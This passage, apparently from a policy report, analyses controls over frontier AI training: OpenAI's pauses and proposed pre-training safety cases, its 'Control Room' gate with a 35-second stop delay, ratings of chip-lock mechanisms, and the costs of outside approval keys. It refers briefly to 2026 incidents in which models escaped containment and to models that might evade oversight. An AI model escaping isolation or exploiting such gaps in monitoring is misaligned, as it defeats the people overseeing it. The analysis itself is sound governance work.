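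OpenAI decided when to stop and when it had enough evidence to start again. Anthropic also decided on its own to delay a training run in 2026. These cases show that a developer can stop training quickly without special chips if its managers want to. They provide little evidence about a developer whose managers want to continue, which is the situation outside approval keys are meant for.

### Safety cases before further training

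On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie safety cases to the decision to deploy a system, whereas OpenAI would ask for one earlier, during training.

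OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of cases where a model pursues the wrong aims. The company describes full safety cases as a goal. It doubts developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. The rule would also share the weaknesses of any gate between stages of training, since the reliability of a safety case depends on the quality of its tests.

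*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. The new practices have already affected its products. According to IT之家, OpenAI accepts that the safety-case process delays releases but thinks it makes progress safer.

### A key gate that the developer controls

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, which can halt a model's output across the company's research systems. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Control Room gives each job an identification number when the job starts. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, and that software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.

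A monitoring system that detects a problem can signal Control Room to end the job. Control Room then rejects all the job's later requests. The model may keep producing output for up to 35 seconds, because the software stores recent approvals instead of checking every request. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. By comparison, a chip with a one-day operating licence could keep running for up to 24 hours after a regulator decided to stop it.

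OpenAI put the gate in the software that runs its models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs, and a safeguard there would be easy to lose. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop producing output. The Insider reports that this rule applied first to research on frontier models, with the rest due to follow within days, and that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system.

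Control Room is therefore a working example of several ideas from earlier sections, including approval for each job and refusal by default. However, it controls only inference. It can stop a reinforcement learning run from generating new attempts, but pretraining could continue because it needs no output from the model.

The larger difference is who controls the gate. OpenAI approves the safety cases and runs the software, so it could change either. Control Room protects the company from its own models and its researchers' mistakes, but it does not protect the public from management's decisions. To give outsiders real control, OpenAI would have to require their signatures and prove that its computers were running the software that checks those signatures. Current hardware cannot provide that proof for a whole frontier run. Ansari noted in April 2026 that the attestation built into Nvidia's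 chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips.

OpenAI has also shown some interest in hardware controls. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that the company's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has called for kill switches in future AI infrastructure. He wants them as a defence against misbehaving models, so they would not necessarily give a regulator or a competitor any say over training.

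### What governments ask for

Government rules mostly require developers to assess and report risks. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess the risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing before release. Ansari examined both approaches and the revoked American executive order, and found that all three relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

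Companies adapt their safety frameworks to the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complied with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its risk process applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might evade oversight. That description excludes a model that nobody is using yet, however much compute has gone into it.

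Outside scrutiny of training is nevertheless growing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's internal systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will examine models during training. The assessors can see checkpoints, source code and training data, and will publish their findings. The article does not mention any power for them to stop a training run. OpenAI linked the agreements partly to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it promised independent assessments of its safety controls.

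### How Ansari rates the hardware

The simplest explanation for the missing locks is that most of them do not exist. Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. He rates each on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-step measure that engineers use to describe how far an invention has progressed:

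| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A working prototype or product exists |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but has no working prototype |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept without a clear way to build it |

The ratings show how little of the hardware in earlier sections is ready:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
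|---|---|
| Physical inspections, export controls and cutting off cloud customers | Currently deployable |
| Locating a chip by signal delay | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Attestation through signed licences | Near-term on existing commercial hardware, requires R&D to resist hostile governments |
| On-chip metering, embedded off-switches and proof of training | Requires R&D |
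| Limits on links between chips | Near-term for outside limits on cluster size, speculative inside the chip |
| Multiparty approval of training runs | Speculative |

Ansari took the ratings from published work and did not test any hardware. Each rating reflects the most advanced version described publicly. When sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious assessment.

The ratings also depend on whether data centre owners cooperate. Software that recognises AI training is rated currently deployable where they do, but only near-term where they disguise their work. A "currently deployable" rating can also apply to only the basic version of a mechanism. Inspectors can visit a data centre today, but Ansari cites a study of AI auditing in which Brundage and colleagues judge the most demanding audits not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Those audits would include surprise visits, destructive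 tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

A complete system of multiparty approval is fairly rated "speculative", but digital signatures from several people are already routine. The system still lacks agreed rules for who signs and hardware that enforces the signatures. Low readiness explains why Anthropic and OpenAI do not use locked chips, but not why no outsider has to approve a job in software. Control Room appeared seven months after Ansari's paper and shows that a developer can already refuse its own jobs automatically.

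### Cost and competition

Cost is a good explanation for why safety frameworks leave out encrypted models, because homomorphic encryption would make training thousands of times more expensive, but it doesn't explain well why they leave out keys. Petrie's security blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of servers for locating chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

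OpenAI has accepted larger costs than these for other safeguards. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Even if that applied to all the compute in a training run, a company whose largest runs grew fivefold a year would make up for it in about six weeks. The 11-day pause was probably expensive too. If it had left 100,000 chips idle, it would have wasted about $19 million at the $1.7 million a day estimated earlier, not counting any lead lost to competitors.

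The fear of falling behind competitors explains more. Anthropic gives it as the reason for weakening its promise to stop. OpenAI made a similar argument on 30 November, when it asked leading developers to agree on common limits. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new level of capability, so that cautious companies did not suffer commercially. For the first level, they would need to show that they could monitor their models well enough.

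The two pauses show that a company can sometimes stop unilaterally despite competition. But they were short, and OpenAI could end them whenever it chose. Giving a key to somebody else would expose the company to a delay of unknown length that its competitors might not share. That risk gives a company reason to avoid adopting a lock alone, but also to want one that applies to everyone. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers.

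Chipmakers may need a different incentive to add such locks. Ansari notes that RAND researchers compared licensed AI chips to Intel On Demand, which lets Intel charge for unlocking features already present in a processor. A lock that only stops customers from training models would earn the chipmaker nothing, except perhaps permission to export.

### Tests, suppliers and the law

Developers also lack reliable tests for deciding when to refuse. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. It redefined automated research in April and July 2026, and the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. This is a strong argument against building a fixed test into a chip, but a weaker one against outside key holders, who could judge the same evidence that Anthropic's chief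 executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge now.

A company's framework can bind only that company. Anthropic cannot put a lock in every Nvidia chip, and a lock in its own chips alone would not restrict its competitors. A developer could ask its suppliers for such hardware or, like OpenAI, employ its own hardware team, but getting the hardware would take years. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as its main protections. A company can start on all four without waiting for chipmakers, competitors or Congress.

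The lack of a legal mandate also matters. OpenAI wrote a framework to explain how it met disclosure laws, so a law requiring compute throttles or approval keys would probably produce commitments about them. But legislators are unlikely to require a mechanism that doesn't exist yet, and chipmakers have little reason to develop one without a mandate. Government funding for prototypes could resolve this impasse without committing anyone to use them.

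Chip locks have received serious attention outside the companies. Ansari's review covers papers from 2022 to 2026 by researchers at universities and policy institutes, and Fist and colleagues list verification technology among seven areas where they want the United States to prepare. They hope to speed up its development so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. Encrypted containment has much less support. None of Ansari's twenty mechanisms involves running an AI entirely in encrypted form, and most proposals for containing a dangerous AI this way have come from individuals posting online.

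### The case for building the tools now

The main argument for starting early is that designing new chips and replacing old ones takes years. A government that waited for clear signs of runaway progress would have only the tools that already existed. Fist and colleagues propose that companies move resources away from the riskiest research once AI passes an agreed threshold, and they likewise think this will be impossible without preparation. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would be worth taking either way.

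Their criteria favour research over immediate deployment. They want policies that:

- restrict only the AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI;
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if automated research turns out not to be dangerous;
- do not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- do not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

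A programme to build and attack a few prototypes would meet all five fairly easily. A compulsory licence on every AI chip would probably fail the first two, because it could interrupt ordinary services. The power to withhold licences would also raise the last concern.

Better verification could also make existing promises more useful. Anthropic will match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence of what they are doing, but it expects to often lack the information to know whether this condition applies. Attested records of training could supply some of that evidence, even if no one held a key that could stop a run. They might show how much compute a competitor's model took or whether the developer had run an agreed test, though they would not prove that the model was safe.

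### The case for other work first

The 2026 incidents are the best evidence for putting the effort into isolation and monitoring instead. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and the September escape in a planned training run, so OpenAI's chips would have held valid licences in both cases. Stronger isolation might have prevented the escapes, and monitoring made it possible to stop the second one. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that isolation was not enough by itself, which makes monitoring even more important.

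There is a strong case for prioritizing evaluations because every approval scheme depends on them. If key holders cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one, stronger cryptographic controls will only enforce their mistakes more reliably. The case for prioritizing security is similar, because controlling a training run does little good once someone has stolen the finished model.

Transparency could come sooner than new chips or much better tests. The Frontier Act, as introduced, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Fist and colleagues want legal requirements to focus on this kind of risk information. They would leave companies to publish most of the science voluntarily, and think the commercial and geopolitical objections to publishing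 it are manageable. More openness would not stop a determined company, but it would help governments judge whether they need stronger controls.

Hardware research would take few people away from testing language models, because the two need different skills and a prototype lock would need only a small team. They compete more for the attention of legislators, who could pass reporting rules now but would have to wait years for most hardware controls. Evaluations, security and monitoring therefore deserve most of the immediate effort, but some hardware research should start alongside them because it takes so long to develop the controls.

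Some questions about approval keys can be answered without new hardware. OpenAI could ask one of its outside assessors to co-sign the safety cases in Control Room, so that a job received its number only after both OpenAI and the assessor had approved it. A trial on a few research jobs would show what evidence an outsider needs, how much delay the second signature adds and what to do when the assessor does not answer. OpenAI could remove the requirement at any time, so the trial would test the approval procedure but not whether the gate could restrain an unwilling developer.
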